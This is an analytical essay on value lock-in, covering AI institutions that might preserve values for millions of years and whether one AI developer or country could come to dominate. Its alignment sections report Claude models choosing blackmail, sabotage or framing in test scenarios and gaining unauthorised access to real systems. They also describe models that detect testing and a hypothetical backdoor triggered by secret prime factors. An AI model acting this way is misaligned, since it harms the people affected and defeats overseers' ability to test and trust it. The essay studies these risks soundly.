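| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

If the constitution with the most first choices wins, the result is A. If the top two go to a run-off, C drops out, its supporters move to B, and B beats A by 60 votes to 40. But C would beat either rival in a direct contest, A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35. Whoever chooses the voting rule can therefore decide which constitution wins. Rules about who may vote could matter even more. If AI systems had votes, for example, a group could win by making more copies of the systems that agreed with it.

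Better reasoning would remove this problem only if it led everyone to the same answer. Stocker, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, doubts that it would. No society could fully have both the broad political participation that Athens valued and the discipline that Sparta valued. If several good ways to live exclude one another, reflection might lead to any of them, depending partly on the procedure.

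Schliesser objects to the values built into the procedure. MacAskill writes that if some values must be locked in, they should be open-minded and "morally exploratory". But many people are not open-minded about their deepest commitments and do not want to be. A religious community that regards its moral law as complete would not see a permanent debate about the good life as neutral. Schliesser also asks who authorised anyone to legislate for humanity, and predicts resentment and political resistance from people who feel ignored. To accommodate these people, a procedure would have to let groups refuse to take part in the exploration, and it might still have to stop those groups from imposing their law on everyone else.

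This is a good reason to stop calling such procedures neutral, but they are still better than fixing an outcome. In the voting example, each of the three constitutions could still win under some reasonable rule, and voters who changed their minds could change the result. A permanent decree in favour of A would allow neither. The bias is easier to correct if people can amend the procedure, although the rule for amendments then matters most. A rule that is too strict makes early mistakes last, while one that is too loose lets a temporary majority abolish the procedure.

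If a rule had an expiry date, as some treaties do, people would have to decide again to keep it, rather than gather the power to remove it. This would suit a voting system or a pause on settling space, where a lapse might do little harm. It would be a bad way to ban a weapon that could destroy civilisation, because one failed renewal could be enough to bring that about.

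## Whether AI could keep a set of values in force for millions of years

A permanent ban on a weapon would need an enforcer that never breaks down, never loses its power and never comes to see the ban differently. Human institutions have trouble doing this for a few centuries. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions made of AI systems could do it for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AGI exists, though not superintelligence, and their argument has four premises:

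1. People will be able to store a complex goal, such as upholding a constitution, without losing any of its detail.
2. They will be able to build AI systems that pursue the goal competently and faithfully.
3. An institution that runs on these systems will be able to detect and reverse any drift in their goals.
4. If the institution dominates the world, it will be able to survive natural disasters and human enemies.

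If all four are true, and most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, the institution could pursue its goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is a claim about what is feasible. People may never build a permanent institution even if they can, just as nobody expects engineers to dam the Strait of Gibraltar, though they probably could.

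### How reliable the institution would have to be

An institution with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a half-life of about 69 years, meaning that it has even odds of lasting that long. For even odds of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of failure, r, must satisfy

(1 − r)^1,000,000 = 0.5.

This gives an r of about 0.7 in a million.

| Yearly chance of failure | Half-life | Chance of lasting a million years |
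|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 years | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 90% |

The risks of failure add up. If war, rebellion, natural disaster and drift each had a one in two million chance of ending the institution in any given year, it would have only a 14 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

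Nobody could confirm such low risks just by waiting to see whether the institution fails. Even 1,000 years without a failure would show only that the yearly risk was probably below 0.3 per cent, and that limit is more than 4,000 times too high. Confidence would have to come from understanding why the institution does not fail.

### Storing a goal without loss

Writing preserves only part of what the writer thought. The Bible still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask its writers about a moral problem created by new technology. An AI system could spend years discussing a constitution with its drafters, including how it should apply to hundreds of unusual cases, and an institution could then store the whole system. If scientists learn to simulate a human brain in full detail, the institution could also store simulations of the drafters' brains.

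Computer files also decay, and the usual remedy is to keep several copies. Suppose that once a year the institution compares its copies bit by bit, a bit being a single 0 or 1. Where they disagree, it accepts the majority's version and corrects the rest. Suppose also that each copy of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong during the year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them go wrong, which has a probability of

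3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 3 million |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million |

Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30. If an AI system takes up ten trillion bits, a little over a terabyte, 29 copies would leave less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that any bit went wrong in a million years. Real storage is far more reliable than this example assumes, and modern error-correcting codes give similar protection in much less space. The same method protects calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result.

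The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If a tenth of them came from a cause that affected every copy at once, such as a fault in the program that repairs them, no number of copies would bring the error rate below 0.1 per cent. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware faults. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all the data on it, however well encoded. Keeping copies on different continents solves that problem, and having separate teams write the repair programs would reduce the risk of a shared fault. The storage premise therefore looks sound.

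Storing a goal is easier than keeping it in force, however. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson points out that software is already immortal and yet "consistently rots". A program from 1990 may be intact but often no longer runs because the computers and software around it have changed. Engineers can deal with some of this by simulating the old computer. They can't keep the rest of the world as it was when the constitution was written, so the AI would have to apply the constitution to circumstances its drafters never imagined.

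### Will an AI pursue the goal it was given?

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and nobody has fully solved it. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version. They say human-level systems would be enough. The institution could ban rival systems, so its own wouldn't have to be cheap or fast, and it could spend decades studying a single design. The systems' values would only need to be close to the intended ones. For example, a system enforcing a weapons ban could misjudge some unusual cases as long as it stopped flagrant violations.

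This is still the weakest premise. An AI system that guards a constitution for a million years will face many situations that its training did not cover, and its values have to hold in those situations too. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarises the pessimistic view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that knowing how a mind developed is little help in predicting what it will want under different conditions.

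Experiments at Anthropic suggest that whether AI could keep a set of values in force depends on how it is trained. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of older Claude models in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

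But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. The team also trained the model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, so that the AI itself was never tempted. This improved the test results about as much with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. In a different experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

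These results count against the most pessimistic view, because the values did carry over to quite different situations, but they fall far short of the reliability a permanent institution would need. If an AI system faced one serious temptation a year and gave in 1 per cent of the time, it would have even odds of lasting only 69 years without giving in. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and an institution could have other systems ready to stop it. However, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. An institution could keep a name the same for a million years, but it would also have to know which of the countless other details of a situation affect the AI's behaviour.

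Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience, reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of the misbehaviour has also occurred outside fiction. During security tests in 2026, Claude models running without their usual cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

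The evidence is more encouraging for problems that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten such problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If AI can do more of this work, an institution with decades to work on these problems might make a lot of progress.

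This evidence does not show that good values would survive while a model spends a long time learning other things. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further training, but that training was also meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction. Anthropic acknowledges that the work with automated researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive training on other tasks. An institution's AI systems would have to learn engineering, diplomacy and whatever else the institution needed over the next 100,000 years.

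The evidence from 2026 bears more on how likely AI is to keep a set of values in force than on whether it could. Companies train commercial models in months and under competitive pressure, while the argument concerns an institution with no rivals and no time limit. Success might be possible under those conditions even if today's methods fail. But anyone who tried to make a constitution permanent with the methods of 2026 would probably end up with a system that enforced something else, at least in unusual cases. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

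Lock-in could happen even if alignment fails. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that if people keep building more capable systems without solving alignment, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world. Its values would replace the ones people chose, and might last.

### Restoring the original to check its successors

An AI system that starts out faithful to a set of values might not stay that way. It has to learn new facts and methods, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as goals seem to be in humans, learning could change them. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the computer carries out its calculations correctly, and a system could reject its original goal through a series of correct calculations.

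One remedy is to keep an untouched copy of the original system. When the working system faces an important decision, the institution starts up the original, explains the situation and asks whether the proposed decision is consistent with the constitution. If the original objects, the institution can investigate the working system and replace it. After each consultation, the institution resets the original so that nothing it has learned can affect the next case. In Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the United States Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

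The institution could also reset ordinary systems to a tested state after each job. Systems that need years of experience could work under less experienced supervisors, which would be less likely to have drifted. If drift were random, several systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote on each decision.

The main difficulty is explaining the situation to the original system. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and 10,000 years later people can copy their minds. The working system proposes that each copy should vote. The original system has never considered this, and its answer may depend on what it is told first. It might agree if first told that copies have hopes and fears like anyone else's, but refuse if first told that a candidate made a million copies of himself the week before an election.

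Finnveden and his co-authors suggest starting many copies of the original, giving each the facts and arguments in a different order, and letting them discuss the case. If they still disagreed, the institution could choose a clearly safe option, even if it was not ideal. It could also prevent its systems from encountering the argument that had caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress, so that hardly any new questions came up.

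A frozen society might well be stable, which is a large part of why the three authors are especially confident about a few million years on Earth. Freezing society is the easiest way to make permanence feasible, but it would be terrible and few people would want it, which makes permanence less likely. An institution that allowed philosophical inquiry might be unable to keep its original values, because institutions that reflected for long enough might all reach similar conclusions wherever they started. Repeatedly resetting minds could itself be a moral catastrophe if the AI systems can suffer.

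The checks would also have to catch nearly all dangerous drift. Suppose that such drift occurs once a century on average and that the checks catch 99.9 per cent of it. The yearly chance of undetected drift is then 1 in 100,000, which gives an even chance of avoiding it for about 69,000 years. For an even chance of avoiding it for a million years, the checks could miss no more than about 1 case in 14,000. This standard may be too strict, because an undetected case might do little harm, but the calculation also leaves out every other way the institution could fail.

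Restoring the original AI system cannot correct a mistake that the original already contained. If the original misunderstood the constitution, every copy will too, and twenty-nine identical copies would vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Systems with different designs would be less likely to share mistakes, but they might also disagree more about what the constitution means. An institution that wants its values to stay the same therefore has a reason to prefer uniformity, which makes it more vulnerable to errors that every copy shares.

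Thorough testing before the original goes into storage could find some of these flaws. But a system might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. It could also misbehave only after receiving a signal that testers cannot produce. For example, it is extremely hard to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but easy to check them by multiplying. A hostile system could behave perfectly until someone gave it the factors of a particular number, and testers who could not find those factors could not trigger the hostile behavior.

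Reading the system's internal activity might reveal such a plan. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it. It is encouraging that the tool detected something the model had not written down, but the finding also raises the worry that some of the model's good behaviour in tests may be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

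The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. These decisions concern what is most useful now, so they are weak evidence that complete understanding is impossible, but they do suggest that it is not close.

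### Surviving disasters and enemies

Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. That is about 1 in a million per year, so if these were the only risks, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors expect an AI civilisation to do much better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. AI systems with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could keep running, and no biological disease could infect them. In one to two billion years the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals, but by then the AI civilisation would have had plenty of time to settle other star systems.

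Human enemies would have little chance against an institution that was already dominant, however it had become so. AI systems would do all its essential work, so strikes could not bring it down. In principle, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people day and night would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or about seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade, and at that rate the cost would be under $20 trillion a year after 20 years. The three authors think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

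They are least sure about cybersecurity. An attack that would damage only part of a divided world might bring down a world with one central authority. Storing copies on every continent would not help if every copy had the same security flaw.

The writer Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, considers lock-in one of the two weakest points in that argument and calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He expects technology to reduce many causes of change, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, and governments' limited control over what happens in their territory. But he sees no particular reason to expect it to end military competition. If several powers remained, each would have to keep adapting to the others. The most productive and aggressive might eventually displace the rest, a result that might be predictable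 but that nobody would have chosen.

Karnofsky's objection greatly limits the argument unless competition ends because attacking becomes too risky or expensive. The objection doesn't refute the feasibility claim, because that claim already assumes a dominant institution. But it does mean that the chance of any set of values lasting for millions of years depends heavily on whether one power, or a very stable agreement between powers, comes to control the world.

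Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens are the most likely threat to an otherwise stable civilisation over such periods. This is a good argument against permanent lock-in, but it has almost no bearing on whether values could stay locked in for the next few million years.

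### Long lives and designed successors

MacAskill describes several further ways to keep values in force. The simplest is for powerful people to stay alive. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

It is unclear how much ageing alone has limited dictators. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg calculated that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power for other reasons.

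Hanson objects that immortality would not keep anyone's values the same. People change their minds during their lives, and cities, firms and nations can last for centuries while their values change greatly. Hanson is right about ordinary long lives. If Stalin had been copied, the copies would have had different experiences and might have come to disagree, or to plot against one another, since each would have wanted power for himself.

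People may eventually be able to keep their values from changing by precisely altering their own beliefs and preferences, most easily if their minds run on computers. A religious zealot could choose to be certain of a doctrine whatever the evidence, and a party loyalist could choose never to support another party and to want to keep that preference. MacAskill worries that this might spread beyond extremists, because communities could strongly pressure members to make themselves incapable of holding views that most people found repellent.

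People could also design the values of those who come after them. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely supported the regime would not need to spy on them. Even in a free society, parents might make sure their children shared the morality of the time. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop in a society that designed its children to share its morality.

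Both methods require giving a mind exactly the values one wants, so they face the same difficulty as aligning AI. A zealot who tried to become certain of a doctrine might end up certain of a slightly different one, and would then have no wish to correct the mistake. Imperfect design could therefore still produce lasting values, though not the intended ones.

New technology has often upset established values. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. At technological maturity, when people have invented everything important, such shocks would stop. Advanced forecasting would also help rulers avoid blunders. Both changes would make it easier to keep any set of values in force, good or bad, but a regime would first have to survive all the inventions along the way.

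### From feasible to likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and outside disruption solid, but are less certain about building faithful systems and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. In 2022, they still thought it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal sources of drift if it wanted to, and that, leaving aliens aside, a society could be stable for a trillion years. The experiments since then give some reason to be less confident about how soon anyone could build such an institution, but much less reason to think that nobody ever could.

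Even if AI could keep a set of values in force for millions of years, perhaps almost nobody would create an institution that they could not later change. Powerful groups would also have to agree on what to preserve, which the three authors see as a much bigger obstacle than the cost. But some authoritarian rulers have clearly wanted lasting influence, and a society made very rich by AI could pay for stability without giving up much else.

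People might also want stability for selfish reasons. If AI made wars and inventions come ten times as often, a person with 50 years left to live would go through as much upheaval as five centuries would bring at today's pace. Keeping their property and position through that could require institutions far more stable than today's. Once people had set up central enforcement and constant checks on important AI systems, making the arrangement last ten times longer might cost little extra.

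MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have lasting effects. He expects the variance in how good the future will be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power. Variance is a squared measure, so this would narrow the typical spread of outcomes by only about 18 per cent. Even by the estimate of someone who takes lock-in very seriously, most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be would remain in 2100.

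## One dominant AI developer or country

Lasting lock-in is much more likely if one power gains control of the world, and some people who study advanced AI think even a modest lead in AI might be enough to make that happen.

Bostrom calls a lead a "decisive strategic advantage" if it gives its holder technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. The holder need not use it. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, and it did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Readers of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a forum post that summarises Bostrom's chapter on the subject, disagreed about whether it could have done so. One thought a ruthless attack in the first year might have succeeded. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities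 would not have crippled it. An advantage that looks overwhelming may not be decisive against a large country that will accept enormous losses.

A power that used a decisive advantage to end all serious competition would create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says the top agency in such a world can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. Bostrom thinks civilisation will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into nation states and international organisations. A singleton could end arms races. But if it governed badly, it would have no neighbours that could take in its people, show it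 better ways to govern or conquer it, as a badly governed country may have today.

### How AI research could widen a lead

The usual argument is that the company or country with the best AI at the start of an intelligence explosion would improve its AI fastest. It could then use its growing lead to stop anyone else from catching up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain why research might speed up suddenly. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI's share of research is small. But if AI did 1 per cent as much research as humans and its contribution grew only tenfold a year, it would match all human researchers within two years and do ten times as much as them one year later.

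Good ideas get harder to find, so more research does not guarantee faster progress. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done so far doubles. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. If r is 1, each doubling in efficiency takes as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each takes about 21 per cent less time than the one before. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long, so progress keeps slowing.

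Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude from the record of past research that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Two further obstacles are the months it takes to train a new AI system from scratch and the computing power that experiments need. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers might find ways around both, but it is hard to know in advance how well these would work.

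Even if an explosion starts, it might not go very far. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed in 2025 that there was about a 60 per cent chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. How far it goes depends on how much software can improve before it reaches the limits of the hardware. Davidson has conceded that the uncertainty about those limits is much wider than the range in their model.

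Either speed-up could transform a race if only one side had it. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, or fourfold in a year. If automated research shortened the doubling time to a month and a half for the leader alone, its software would improve 256-fold in a year. It would then be 64 times as efficient as the software of a rival that started level. This assumes that the rival neither automates its own research nor copies the leader's, and either assumption could easily fail.

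### Why the type of growth matters

Even when two rivals have the same technology, a small lead can become a large one if growth is faster than exponential. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio between them stays constant. If one economy is 10 per cent larger than another and both grow by 3 per cent a year, it will still be 10 per cent larger in a century.

The result is very different if growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. A simple case is

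dx/dt = x²,

where x is the size of an economy or the capability of an AI project. Doubling x makes it grow four times as fast in absolute terms, and twice as fast in percentage terms. If x starts at 1/10 for the leader and 1/11 for the follower, their sizes at time t are 1/(10 − t) and 1/(11 − t).

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's size relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.091 | 1.1 times |
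| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 times |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 times |
| 9.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 times |

By time 9.9, a 10 per cent lead has become an elevenfold one, but the follower still reaches every level exactly one unit of time after the leader. For example, the leader reaches a size of 10 at time 9.9, and the follower reaches it at time 10.9. The ratio between them has grown because the leader can now achieve more during that one unit.

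Under the equation, the leader would also become infinitely large at time 10, which is impossible, so growth must slow at some point. If both sides stopped growing at a size of 10, the follower would catch up one unit of time after the leader reached that size. Such a lead is temporary unless the leader uses it to do something the follower cannot later undo.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. If the growth equation were dx/dt = √x, the same 10 per cent lead would shrink to about 0.6 per cent by time 9.9.

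History offers some support for more than one of these patterns. Davidson's report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving finds that economic growth has sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years. Since 1900, however, output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year, with no sign of acceleration. AGI and robots could restart the acceleration because an economy could use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

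Imitation would also pull the two sides together. At RAND, an American research organisation, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled two competing economies to find out when a lead would grow anyway. It can do so without an intelligence explosion, if better AI leads to wider use and wider use provides data that improve the AI. With plenty of chips, the condition is

β × ρ > a × b,

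where β is how strongly use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and a and b are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. If each gap would close at 20 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. Two effects of 0.3 each would be enough, since their product is 0.09. A shortage of chips need not save the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on more of them.

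Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen settings. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, while in about half of them the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are a poor guide to real probabilities, because the wide range for one setting meant that about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. On this evidence, extreme dominance depends mostly on whether an intelligence explosion happens. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs that assumed one produced a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others.

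### How close the race is in late 2026

Test scores suggest that the leading AI developers are still close rivals. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 159, 157, 156 and 155 on it, with overlapping margins of error. Scores had risen a lot by November, but the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were again roughly level. A company could still have a larger lead in models it has not released.

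Followers are not far behind. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025 and about four months in the first part of 2026. The lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October 2026, but this is a narrower measure, so the general gap may not have widened. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests. Moonshot published those results itself, so it may have chosen tests that favor its model.

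Falling costs help followers too. Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had been falling about 13-fold a year. A company that cannot afford to match the leader's current system today may be able to do so next year. But the leader also benefits, because it can run more copies of its best system for the same money.

The figures for computing power more strongly suggest that a few developers or countries could dominate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. It also reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which means that chip owners control a scarce resource. In November, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger, had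 about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two sites cannot establish the ratio between the countries' total computing capacity, but the gap between these sites is much larger than the gap between the countries' models.

High set-up costs, one of Arthur's causes of increasing returns, also favour large firms. The political scientist Allan Dafoe points out in *AI Governance* that these costs tend to leave the market for a digital service with one or a few big companies. So far AI has several, and they are spending heavily to stay competitive.

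The evidence from 2026 points to rivalry between companies and a substantial United States advantage over China in computing power. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in an intelligence explosion. In the growth example, the leader is only 20 per cent ahead halfway through, so we would expect a near tie early on even if one side were going to pull far ahead. A constant four-month lag would also matter much more if progress sped up, because at ten times the present pace it would amount to 40 months of progress at today's rate.

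Whether one company or country comes to dominate AI depends heavily on which inputs AI needs to improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. The classic kind involves software alone. It would favour a company that already had the best models and plenty of chips, and it could happen inside a few buildings. If progress also required new chip designs and many more factories, it would involve more companies and probably take longer, and China's manufacturing strength would count for more.

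### Imitation and theft

A leader has to make discoveries that a follower can copy. Dafoe notes that just knowing something is possible can greatly speed up a competitor's research. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to work out its answers. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), publishing the graph was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to its model, rivals can also collect the model's answers and train their own models on them.

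A country would find it difficult to stop its technology from spreading, because its own firms would profit from selling it abroad. Suppose that American companies develop AGI first. Most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so some of their best customers will be foreign firms. German manufacturers, for example, could pay an American AI to tell their staff how to build better robots. Germany would then have both the robots and the knowledge to make more. The American government could ban such sales, but that would make its own companies poorer and might drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

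Forethought considers this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. It concludes that the leading country probably could, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. A group that had seized power inside the country might make that effort. Forethought thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their current controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Those controls have also encouraged China to build its own chips, so extending them could have similarly mixed results.

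Theft would be the fastest form of imitation. A trained model is a set of files, and a thief who copied its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would get the result of years of work at once. The thief would still need chips to run the model. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies, and so do much less research with them.

Stolen technology also goes out of date faster as progress accelerates. If a follower in the growth example always has what the leader had half a unit of time earlier, the leader is 10 per cent ahead at time 5 but six times as far along at time 9.9. Spies and engineers who could keep a country competitive at today's pace might therefore be too slow during an intelligence explosion, unless AI sped up their work as well.

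### Coalitions against a leader

Countries behind the leader can also combine their economies through trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If larger economies grew faster and everyone had the same technology, the other countries could trade with each other as one economy three times as large, and would outgrow the United States. Under these assumptions, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else combined.

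An early lead in AI might let one country produce more than half of the world's output. Britain's share of the world economy rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70 per cent. America and its allies together already produce more than half. However, no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, so a sudden end to trade could greatly reduce the leader's output. A leader that expected its economy to double every few weeks might accept that loss, because growth would soon make up for it.

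The allies in a dominant bloc would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. A shared ideology or an agreement enforced by AI systems could hold a bloc together. A single country faces less risk of splitting, because its government can stop a region from breaking away.

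A lone company would need a far greater advantage. In a reply to Bostrom included in KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. Small groups with a new technology usually sell it, and in wartime they share it with allies. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times more productive, so the AI industry's growth since 2014 has made this objection much weaker.

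Physical capital would still be a serious obstacle. The world's factories, machines and other productive capital are worth about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories could overtake everyone else in nine months if they doubled every month, since nine doublings would bring the total to $512 trillion. If they doubled once a year, it would take about nine years, and other companies would probably have built comparable AI by then. A Forethought author at first expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, but later came to think much faster doubling was plausible, because a software intelligence explosion could make AI far more capable before the company started building.

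A reader of Katja Grace's post objected that a project would not need half the world economy if it could defeat the world's armies or steal what others produced. Christiano replied that a very rich firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to get away with stealing everyone else's. Governments would have strong reasons to step in, and a foreign rival might attack before the lead became decisive.

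A coalition much stronger than the leader can still fail, because the leader can recruit some of its potential opponents. One precedent is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, which began with only a few hundred soldiers. Imported diseases killed many of the defenders, and many local people who resented the old rulers fought alongside the Spanish, wrongly expecting to benefit from the new order. An AI company or its government could similarly offer cheap technology to any country that stayed out of a hostile alliance.

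Waiting would make resistance harder. Sytsma tested a response that began only once the leader's income was five times that of the follower's side. During an intelligence explosion, even strong restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12 per cent of cases, and otherwise delayed it by about a year. Late action worked considerably better when the lead came from slower feedback through sales and investment. But the leader might still look like an ordinary successful competitor when a response would do the most good.

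### Permanent division without a winner

An outcome can last even if no single developer or country becomes dominant. If defending territory took far fewer resources than attacking it, and this remained true, several powers could each keep what they had indefinitely. In Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill argues that the initial division of resources would then matter enormously, because conquest could no longer change it.

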